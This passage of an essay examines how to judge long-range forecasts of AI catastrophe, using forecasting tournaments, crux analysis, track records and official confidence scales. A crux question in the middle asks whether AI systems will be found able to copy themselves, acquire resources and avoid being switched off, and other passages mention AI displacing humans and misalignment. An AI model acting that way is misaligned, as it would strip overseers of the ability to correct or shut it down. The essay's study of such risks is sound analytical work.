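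Fisher and Severini put most of the burden of proof on those who expect a transformation, and compare the most confident version of that view to a faith. They add that the belief can help bring about what it predicts, because governments and companies that think human-level AI is inevitable will race to build it first. This criticism is fair to Kurzweil but applies less well to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a break in the pattern rather than a continuing trend, because until now every invention has had to come from a human mind.

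If they are right about that, the successes and failures of human inventors and forecasters are poor evidence for or against them. So they can't cite the Wright brothers' success while dismissing Kahn's failed prediction of human hibernation as irrelevant to what a superintelligence would achieve.

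## Testing long-range views on questions that resolve soon

Someone who distrusts every reference class can still compare two views of the far future by what they imply about the next few years. She picks a near-term event that one view makes more probable than the other does, and asks supporters of each view to write down the event's probability in advance. When the outcome is known, she updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying her odds between the two views by the ratio of the probabilities the two sides gave that outcome. Because the probabilities are on record, neither side can later claim to have expected a result it had called unlikely.

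It is hard to find a near-term event on which two long-range views disagree. Someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity in 2060 and someone who expects it to end poverty that year may both expect very capable and mostly obedient systems in 2030. If they assign the same probability to every event before then, every likelihood ratio is 1, and observing those events won't help us judge which of them is right.

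### The 2022 tournament

The largest attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked yet, they scored people on the longest-range questions by how well they predicted other participants' answers.

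The AI experts and the superforecasters disagreed most about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, while the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12 and 2.13 per cent.

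Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe when nobody can soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

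The overestimate is hard to excuse. The other pattern, extreme forecasts for 2100 alongside ordinary ones for 2025, is weaker evidence, because an honest follower of Yudkowsky and Soares would show it too. They consider the outcome easy to predict but the steps leading to it hard to predict. If Karger and colleagues are right, their explanation should also apply to the superforecasters, since a very low figure for 2100 won't embarrass them soon either.

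### What had happened by mid-2025

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts, and both groups turn out to have underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The experts had expected this in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened on four tests of AI. (MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts.)

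| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Suppose that in 2022 a reader gave a credence of 0.2 to the experts' picture of AI progress and 0.8 to the superforecasters', or odds of 1 to 4. The gold medal multiplies those odds by 3.7, which gives 3.7 to 4, or a credence of 0.48 in the experts' picture. If AI had fallen short, the multiplier would have been 0.914/0.977, or about 0.94, and her credence would have fallen only to 0.19, because both groups thought the medal unlikely.

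Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65, which would take her credence to 0.94. That is too high, because the four results share a cause. Language models improved faster than either group expected, and anyone who has learned that from MATH should be less surprised by MMLU. The right combined ratio is between 3.7 and 65, probably closer to 3.7. This ratio also compares only these two pictures. A third forecaster who had given the gold medal a 50 per cent chance would have a ratio of nearly six over the experts on that question.

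Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. People who know a technology well may simply be more optimistic about it, in which case the AI experts' greater accuracy was partly luck.

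The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat the very simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

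The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run estimates to trust. It divided the participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their views on the risks up to 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Skill at short-range forecasting could still be useful for long-range questions, since thirty-eight questions, several with common causes, may be too few to rank people who are nearly equally good. But for now nobody can choose between extinction risks of 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent by looking at which group did better up to 2025. One of the best performers was a rule that extends the current trend, and it gives no estimate of extinction risk.

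### Searching for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, before publishing the tournament's results, the institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. This project also helps answer a doubt some readers raised when the results came out that July. Scott Alexander, for example, thought many of the tournament's participants had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction before.

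Rosenberg and colleagues asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, a narrower definition than Carlsmith's. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online, and held video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the worried group's from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of the worried group lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

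Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could state the other's arguments roughly as the other side would have. Scientists who collaborate with their opponents don't often give up their theories either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of such scientists, about 34 per cent reported a change of belief, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. But those scientists could usually run an experiment, while the people arguing about 2100 could only look for questions that would resolve by 2030.

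They called such a question a *crux*, and came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The institute turned 33 of these into questions on which each person spent about ten minutes, and four into questions that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it did not.

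To measure how much a crux matters to someone, they first need a measure of her uncertainty. If she gives the catastrophe a probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is 0 when she is certain either way and largest at 0.5. Write U for the catastrophe and C for the crux. The *value of information* of C is the amount by which she expects her uncertainty to fall when she learns the answer:

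H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U given C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U given not C))

Dividing this by H(P(U)) gives the share of her uncertainty that the answer would remove. An answer that showed for certain whether the catastrophe happens would score 100 per cent.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a strong crux. A participant gives the catastrophe a 25 per cent chance and the crux a 20 per cent chance. If the crux happens, her estimate of the catastrophe drops to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7 per cent. The crux removes only about 5 per cent of her uncertainty, because the large drop is unlikely and she will probably make only the small upward revision. The best crux for each worried participant typically removed about this much. For the sceptics, the typical figure was nearly 10 per cent, but they had much less uncertainty to begin with.

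When a forecaster expects her estimate to change little, the reason is partly arithmetic. If her estimate is 0.1 per cent, she can't consistently think she has more than a one in ten chance of reaching 1 per cent, because her average future estimate would then be above 0.1 per cent. Events could still raise her estimate a lot, but she has to consider that unlikely.

Some popular topics had no value for the median person in either group. These included whether the American economy would grow by 4 per cent a year up to 2030, and whether AI would write successful apps and publish review articles by itself. A question about AI solving novel mathematical problems had no value for the median sceptic and almost none for the median worried participant.

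Each group's most valuable question with a 2030 deadline was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics wanted to know whether superforecasters would come to put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent or more, and the worried group wanted to know whether several named safety researchers would halve their estimates. This seems a reasonable way to learn from other people, but it postpones the problem, since those people will need evidence of their own.

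### How much of the gap a question would close

A question can matter to two people even if learning the answer wouldn't bring their views closer. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculate a question's *value of discrimination*, which is how much the disagreement between two people should shrink once they know the answer.

The best question on this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The researchers work through one pair of participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

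| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Combining their two probabilities for the finding gives 22 per cent. Weighting the two possible gaps by 22 and 78 per cent gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. The researchers measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where the reduction is 5.35 per cent, which they convert to a gap of 21.48 points. On either calculation, about 95 per cent of the disagreement would remain.

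If the testers find the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than they do now. Their views will move closer only if the testers find nothing, and then only because Yael becomes less worried. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake to a finding of dangerous abilities, going from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but that would still leave a wide gap.

Other questions should push the two groups apart. One is whether the safety researchers will halve their estimates. If they did, the median worried participant would drop from 25 to 6 per cent and the median sceptic wouldn't move, which would narrow the gap, but both groups think that unlikely. The researchers probably won't change their minds, in which case the worried group will become a little more worried and the sceptics will stay where they are.

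The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* offers one reason why no question did better. If two people knew of one question that would settle most of their dispute, they would probably have disagreed less to begin with. The participants' other answers suggest a second reason. Both groups thought it likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the worried. They differed over what would follow. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Over a thousand years, the two groups gave fairly similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI, 40 per cent among the worried and 30 per cent among the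 sceptics. Testing how capable AI is in 2030 would therefore do little to settle their disagreement about the centuries after it becomes powerful.

One limitation of the method is that participants considered each crux separately. If AI copies itself, it is more likely to also write and deploy new AI, but nobody asked participants what they would think if both happened. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests using the other person's model with one's own probabilities. That might reveal more than asking about one crux at a time, because two people can agree on every probability they have discussed and still disagree about which events lead to which.

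### Conditional trees

The institute also tried finding good questions through interviews. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked each of 21 experts and three superforecasters for an event that would greatly change their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI, then for a later event that would matter if the first had happened, and so on. The answers form a branching diagram, with a probability on each branch. The researchers used the interviews to write 75 questions precise enough to score.

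Eight forecasters, nearly all of them official superforecasters, then rated the questions by value of information. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions with the most users on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 rated higher than all ten website questions. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites.

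Even a question nine times as informative can still be only slightly informative. The most informative question overall, about AI causing large numbers of deaths by 2050 and a feeble response, would remove about 6 per cent of a forecaster's uncertainty. The best question for 2030, about AI systems shutting people out of their bank accounts, an election or the internet on a large scale, would remove about 3.5 per cent. The best website question would remove 0.28 per cent. The websites had relatively few questions about harm from AI or whether developers can control it, and more about how fast the technology is moving. People who follow those sites are therefore mostly watching forecasts on questions whose answers would hardly change these superforecasters' views.

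With only eight forecasters, the factor of nine is very rough. The ratings also measure only how much people think they would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether they actually do. This seems important because someone who dislikes the answer may decide that the question was badly worded.

### Newer evidence about the pace of AI

The institute has since set up a standing panel to forecast AI progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, an AI must outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. If it arrives this century, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. In 2022 the superforecasters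 had expected slower progress than the experts on all four AI tests above. The two groups no longer seem far apart on timing, though the comparison is loose because the panel has different members and answered a different question. Judging by recent benchmarks, the institute thinks the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

Another test comes from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over more and more AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and co-author Eli Lifland graded the predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable quantities had advanced at very roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most other predictions were on schedule. If that pace held, an event the scenario places at the end of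 2027, 33 months after publication, would take about 51 months and arrive in mid-2029.

Two forecasters graded their own predictions, which is not ideal, but the predictions were specific enough for anyone to check. The result is evidence against the view that AI would stall in 2025, and mild evidence against the scenario's dates. It is much weaker evidence about the later part of the scenario, because the predictions for 2025 mostly extended existing trends, whereas the arrival of superintelligence depends on AI speeding up its own development. Someone who expects this feedback to be weak could have made nearly the same predictions for 2025.

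AI systems are also starting to make forecasts. The institute's ForecastBench tests them on questions whose answers aren't yet known, so the answers can't have been in their training data. In October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 on the benchmark, and the best language model had 0.101. Extrapolating the trend, the institute expected models to match superforecasters in late 2026. Machines can answer thousands of questions a week, so we will soon know far more about their calibration than about any person's. But these questions are short-range too. A more interesting test would be to train a model only on text written before 1960 and ask it about technology in 2000, because its answers could be scored at once. Researchers would have to keep every later fact out of the training text, and the test would still cover a period in which people rather than AI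 did the inventing.

### Who has a record

People who warn about AI sometimes speak as if events had already proved them right. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), the LessWrong writer Jotto999 objected to Yudkowsky teasing people for slowly adopting views on AI that he had held for years. Jotto999 complained that Yudkowsky had no public set of scored probabilities to show that he forecasts better than they do.

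The same year, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people who trust Yudkowsky's judgement tend to forget his failures. One example is his early belief that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably destroy humanity.

One reply is that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he held that belief and later rejected it, and that a critic's selection of failures is no fairer than an admirer's selection of successes. Another is that most good thinkers have never entered a forecasting tournament, and we judge them by their arguments. Both replies are reasonable, but someone who wants credit for being right as well as for arguing well needs to have made predictions that could have turned out false.

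Yudkowsky has made at least one such prediction that came true. In a public exchange around the start of 2022, he gave AI at least a 16 per cent chance of reaching gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who expected smoother progress, gave it less than 8 per cent. AI reached that standard, so the likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour is at least 2. A ratio of 2 should move someone who had found their views of AI progress equally plausible to about 67 per cent for Yudkowsky's. The result supports Yudkowsky's view, but not nearly enough to justify a 99.5 per cent chance of death from AI, and Christiano could dispute that figure without changing his olympiad forecast.

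The same standard applies to the sceptics. One participant in the adversarial collaboration put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. No record of short-range forecasts could show that a person is reliable at such odds, because that would take billions of forecasts.

### What a correct benchmark forecast says about unknown physics

The institute does not settle how much we should trust a group's predictions about 2100 if its predictions about 2030 prove right. That depends on which of the group's claims we are judging.

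An accurate forecast of benchmark results supports the view about the pace of AI that it was based on. If that view also implies that superintelligence will arrive this century, the forecast supports that too, though less strongly. It gives some indirect support to the acceleration claim, since a system that learns mathematics quickly may also learn chemistry quickly. It gives little support to the limits claim, which depends on how heavily engineering relies on experiments. It does not support the new-physics claim, which depends on what the laws of nature are, because an AI's mathematics scores would be the same whether or not a fifth force exists.

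Suppose benchmark results persuade someone to raise her credence in superintelligence this century from 40 to 80 per cent. She also accepts the earlier illustrative estimate that a superintelligence would have a 0.11 per cent chance of exploiting unknown fundamental physics. Her credence that both will happen doubles, from 0.044 to 0.088 per cent, but her credence that a superintelligence would exploit such physics, if somebody built one, stays at 0.11 per cent. A writer who cites the olympiad as a reason to take faster-than-light travel seriously has confused the first probability with the second.

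Some observations in the next ten years could bear on physics more directly:

- Several laboratories reproduce an effect in ordinary matter that known laws appear to forbid. This would count against Carroll's argument and matter more than anything else on the list.
- Experiments at distances below 10 micrometres, where direct limits on new forces are weak, find a force or fail to find one.
- An AI works out from existing data that an established theory fails under some specific condition, and a new experiment confirms it. This would bear on whether an AI could find such effects, and on whether they exist.
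- An AI predicts a superconductor that works at a much higher temperature than any known one, and a laboratory makes it. This would support the limits claim, but it would probably be a consequence of known laws.
- The number of experiments that AI-designed materials and machines need before they work falls steeply, or stops falling.

We can estimate how much the first would change our credence that usable effects exist, which we earlier put at about 0.011. Suppose a reproducible laboratory anomaly has a 20 per cent chance of appearing within ten years if usable effects exist, and a 0.5 per cent chance if they don't, since several groups can make the same mistake. The likelihood ratio is then 40, and an anomaly would raise the credence to about 0.31. With the other inputs unchanged, the chance that a superintelligence would exploit unknown physics would rise from 0.11 per cent to about 3 per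 cent. Ten years without an anomaly would lower the credence in usable effects only from 0.011 to about 0.009. These numbers are invented, but someone who wants to argue about unknown physics could substitute her own and look for evidence in physics journals rather than on AI leaderboards.

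## Whether to state a number, and how to state confidence in it

Invented probabilities are useful for showing how an argument works, but people sometimes ask governments to act on probabilities that have little more basis. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should refuse in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic activity, or to companies using them privately.

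### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do. Comparing a driver with a different set of drivers might raise or lower an insurer's estimate by 20 per cent, which is still accurate enough for setting prices. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and fatal accidents as reference classes for human extinction from AI. None of these is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

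Another way to get a number is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can extrapolate how often large ones occur, and they can use physics to estimate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. Narayanan and Kapoor found that both groups' written explanations were mostly speculation anyone might produce.

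A good track record might make up for poor explanations, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a record can show who is good at estimating rare disasters. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that the second says 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. It would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster scores better.

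These figures are so large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck accounts for nearly all the difference in their scores. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough with either score. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1 per cent, roughly 1,000 are enough. In principle, then, a test could detect whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. But nobody has 1,000 questions that resemble human extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about reference classes still applies.

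They also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to work on it, and a forecaster who fears the severe penalty for calling something impossible may report the top of her range. The second reason is weaker. If a forecaster thinks the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, she should report the average, about 0.5 per cent. That is much closer to the higher figure, but she isn't exaggerating, because she needs the average to calculate the expected damage.

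The philosopher Carissa Véliz made a simpler version of the argument in September 2026. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that she thinks estimates vary so widely because "we are clueless", and that we therefore learn little about the world from them. Yet she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than people who give higher figures, a judgment she could hardly make if she knew nothing relevant.

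### What a number adds

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, defends giving probabilities for one-off events, mainly on practical grounds. If an expert reports that people are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050, she might mean 5 per cent or 25 per cent, and a space agency might plan differently in each case. With a percentage, the agency would know which she meant. Alexander adds that good forecasters' numbers have value even when no formula produced them, because an oil trader who used them to anticipate political events would do better than one who guessed.

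Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander about the principle. They object that forecasts of AI catastrophe in particular are unreliable, whereas Alexander's oil trader example depends on forecasters who have been right about similar events. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly, but he still thinks a number is the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

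One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples seems to support him. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. They cite this to show that people interpret the same number very differently, and say they would use the word only for a figure about a thousand times lower (0.015 per cent). But if Khan had said only that she was an optimist, nobody would have discovered the disagreement.

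Another common reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. By the earlier cost-benefit formula, a $50 billion rule that would certainly prevent a $10 trillion disaster is worth adopting if the disaster's probability is above 0.5 per cent. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower, whether or not it has published an estimate.

However, a government can reject a rule for other reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state shouldn't justify restricting people's freedom with controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On that view, a minister could privately put the risk at 2 per cent and still think she has no right to impose the rule, because she couldn't justify her figure to the people the rule would restrict. This is a serious argument about political legitimacy, but her 2 per cent could still be meaningful.

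A single probability of catastrophe, even an accurate one, is not enough to choose a policy. A reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody intervenes, so it is clear what their estimate is based on. AI has no such baseline, because developers try to make their systems controllable as part of making them sell. If a forecaster says 5 per cent, we need to know whether she is assuming present policy or allowing for new laws. To judge a proposed rule, a government needs one estimate with the rule and one without it.

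### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that these probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". They recommended policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. If a policy is worthwhile whatever the probability, people don't need to agree on the probability to adopt it.

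But some policies involve a trade-off. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that openly releasing powerful models would help if AI is an ordinary technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend cautiously encouraging open releases for now. They don't give a number, but it is hard to see how they could recommend this without judging an uncontrollable superintelligence to be fairly improbable, or at least far off.

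The same essay calls catastrophic misalignment (an AI causing disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions) a *speculative risk*, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the matter. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes this category. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a speculative risk is the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid shows that a probability can be useful while a risk is still speculative. An international network issued a warning because the estimate was above 1 per cent, and astronomers then gave the asteroid priority. The estimate reached 3.1 per cent in February before new observations took it almost to zero within a week. But Narayanan and Kapoor would point out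 that astronomers had a good theory of orbits to base their estimates on.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction". They consider technical progress more predictable than its social effects, which explains why they could also sign a joint statement with their opponents. In that statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) expect AI to master existing benchmarks by about 2028 but to keep failing at some routine tasks through at least 2029.

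Their newest policy essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), argues that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on harm that has already happened, but it does not discuss probability estimates. They still count the 2024 essay as part of the foundation in *At a glance*, a list of their most important work with entries up to August 2026.

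A product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus disagreed with the 2024 essay in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argued that numerical forecasts make people accountable because we can see who is consistently right about AI progress. That is true of AI progress, where both sides accept forecasts, but it doesn't help with forecasts of extinction.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (6 October 2026), Alexander addresses Pinker, a psychologist who doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep increasing. He argues that the "default hypothesis" is that each generation of models will be better than the last, and that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to stop at any particular level. He gives no probability, and "default hypothesis" could mean 55 per cent or 95 per cent. Alexander is a committed defender of numbers, but he often argues in words,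 here perhaps because his dispute with Pinker is about reasons.

### Two kinds of 50 per cent

When someone puts a number on a claim, we learn how likely she thinks it is, but not how much evidence she has. Alexander gives a 50 per cent chance of heads both for a fair coin and for one he suspects is biased, without knowing which way. He thinks this is fine because anyone who wants to know about the evidence can ask. But policymakers can't always ask, and the amount of evidence affects what they should do next.

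The *resilience* of a credence is how little we would expect it to move on further evidence. (Narayanan and Kapoor use the same word for a society's ability to withstand harm, which is unrelated.) Suppose someone has tossed a coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads. She also has a new laboratory procedure that nobody has tried. She gives 50 per cent to heads on the next toss and 50 per cent to the procedure working on the next attempt. One simple way to update such estimates is

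new credence = (0.5 × w + s) / (w + n)

where s is the number of successes in n new trials, and w measures how much her earlier evidence counts, expressed as a number of trials. For the coin w is 1,000. For the procedure it might be 2, which amounts to treating every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible. Now she gets nine heads in ten tosses, and the procedure also works nine times out of ten.

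| | Before | After nine successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Coin (w = 1,000) | 50% | 50.4% |
| New procedure (w = 2) | 50% | 83% |

Bayes' rule works the same way in both cases. Her long record rules out a strongly biased coin, so she treats the nine heads as luck, but she has no such record for the procedure.

If she has to bet immediately on the next trial, the difference doesn't matter, because both chances are 50 per cent. But if she can wait, she could learn from ten more attempts at the procedure whether to build a laboratory around it, whereas ten more tosses would be a waste of time. Low resilience is therefore often a reason to do research before making an expensive commitment.

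An estimate can be resilient without resting on good evidence. The earlier estimate of 0.11 per cent for a superintelligence exploiting unknown fundamental physics depends on several guesses, but it will probably change little over the next ten years because little relevant evidence is likely to arrive. A reproducible laboratory anomaly would raise it sharply, but with the numbers used there, the chance of seeing one in that time is only 0.7 per cent. If none appears, the estimate falls to about 0.09 per cent.

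For this reason, it helps to describe confidence in more than one way. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser distinguish between three things: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite this work, think forecasts of AI catastrophe do badly on the first two.

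### Giving a range

A forecaster can show weak evidence in the number itself by giving a range, which philosophers call an *imprecise probability*. She might give 49 to 51 per cent for the coin and 10 to 80 per cent for an unfamiliar claim. Strictly, she has a set of probabilities and updates each by Bayes' rule. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move her range for the unfamiliar claim from 10–80 per cent to about 31–94 per cent.

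The main benefit of giving a range is that a forecaster doesn't have to claim precision she lacks. A range also shows when more precision would be useful. If a precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 0.01 per cent, people who put it at 0.38 per cent and 3 per cent can agree to take the precaution. If the threshold is 0.5 per cent, as for the $50 billion rule, it falls between their estimates and they have to keep arguing.

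The main difficulty is deciding what to do when the threshold falls inside the range. The philosopher Adam Elga illustrated this with two bets. In bet A you lose $10 if a claim is true and win $15 if it is false, and in bet B you win $15 if it is true and lose $10 if it is false. Someone with a range of 10 to 80 per cent gets these average results:

| | At 10% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | gain $12.50 | lose $5 |
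| Bet B | lose $7.50 | gain $10 |

Each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so many rules for using ranges allow her to refuse A and then refuse B, even though taking both would earn her $5 for certain. A person with any single probability would accept at least one of them. She could avoid the mistake by considering both bets together, but people seldom know what choices will come next. A cautious rule that judges each bet by the worst probability in the range would also make her refuse both.

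A range also depends on starting assumptions. If an official starts with every probability between 0 and 1, no finite amount of evidence of this kind will narrow her range. Grossi thinks we can't justify even a range for the ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. He draws on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between *risk*, where the odds are known, and *uncertainty*, where they are not. This is a good reason not to treat the ends of a range as firm limits. But the official still has to decide, and a rough range with its assumptions stated seems more useful to her than none.

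### Likelihood and confidence in official reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the US intelligence agencies have long had to report uncertain judgements to governments, and both separate likelihood from confidence. The IPCC has used its present guidance since 2010. The intelligence agencies follow a directive called ICD 203, whose current scale dates from 2015.

| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
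|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

An event with a probability of 85 per cent is "very likely" on the scale intelligence analysts use (ICD 203) but only "likely" on the one climate scientists use (the IPCC's). Neither scale is much help with very small probabilities, so anyone who wants to discuss unknown physics will need numbers. ICD 203 has no term for anything below 1 per cent, and the IPCC's lowest term covers both one in 200 and one in a billion.

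IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. They are not supposed to treat these levels as probabilities. For very high emissions, the panel's 2021 report gives a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It adds that a rise approaching 2 metres "cannot be ruled out", though the panel has low confidence in this projection because scientists do not understand well enough how ice sheets break up. Readers can therefore see both the main forecast and the worse possibility, and why the panel is unsure about the latter.

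Under ICD 203, confidence depends on the reasoning, the analysts' understanding of the subject, and the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them. In January 2025 the CIA told the press that it had "low confidence" that a research-related origin of the Covid-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one. The CIA thought a research-related origin more likely, but its evidence was weak. Someone reading the statement quickly could think the CIA considered that origin improbable.

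These scales exist because people interpret ordinary words differently. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to write it, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. He later asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

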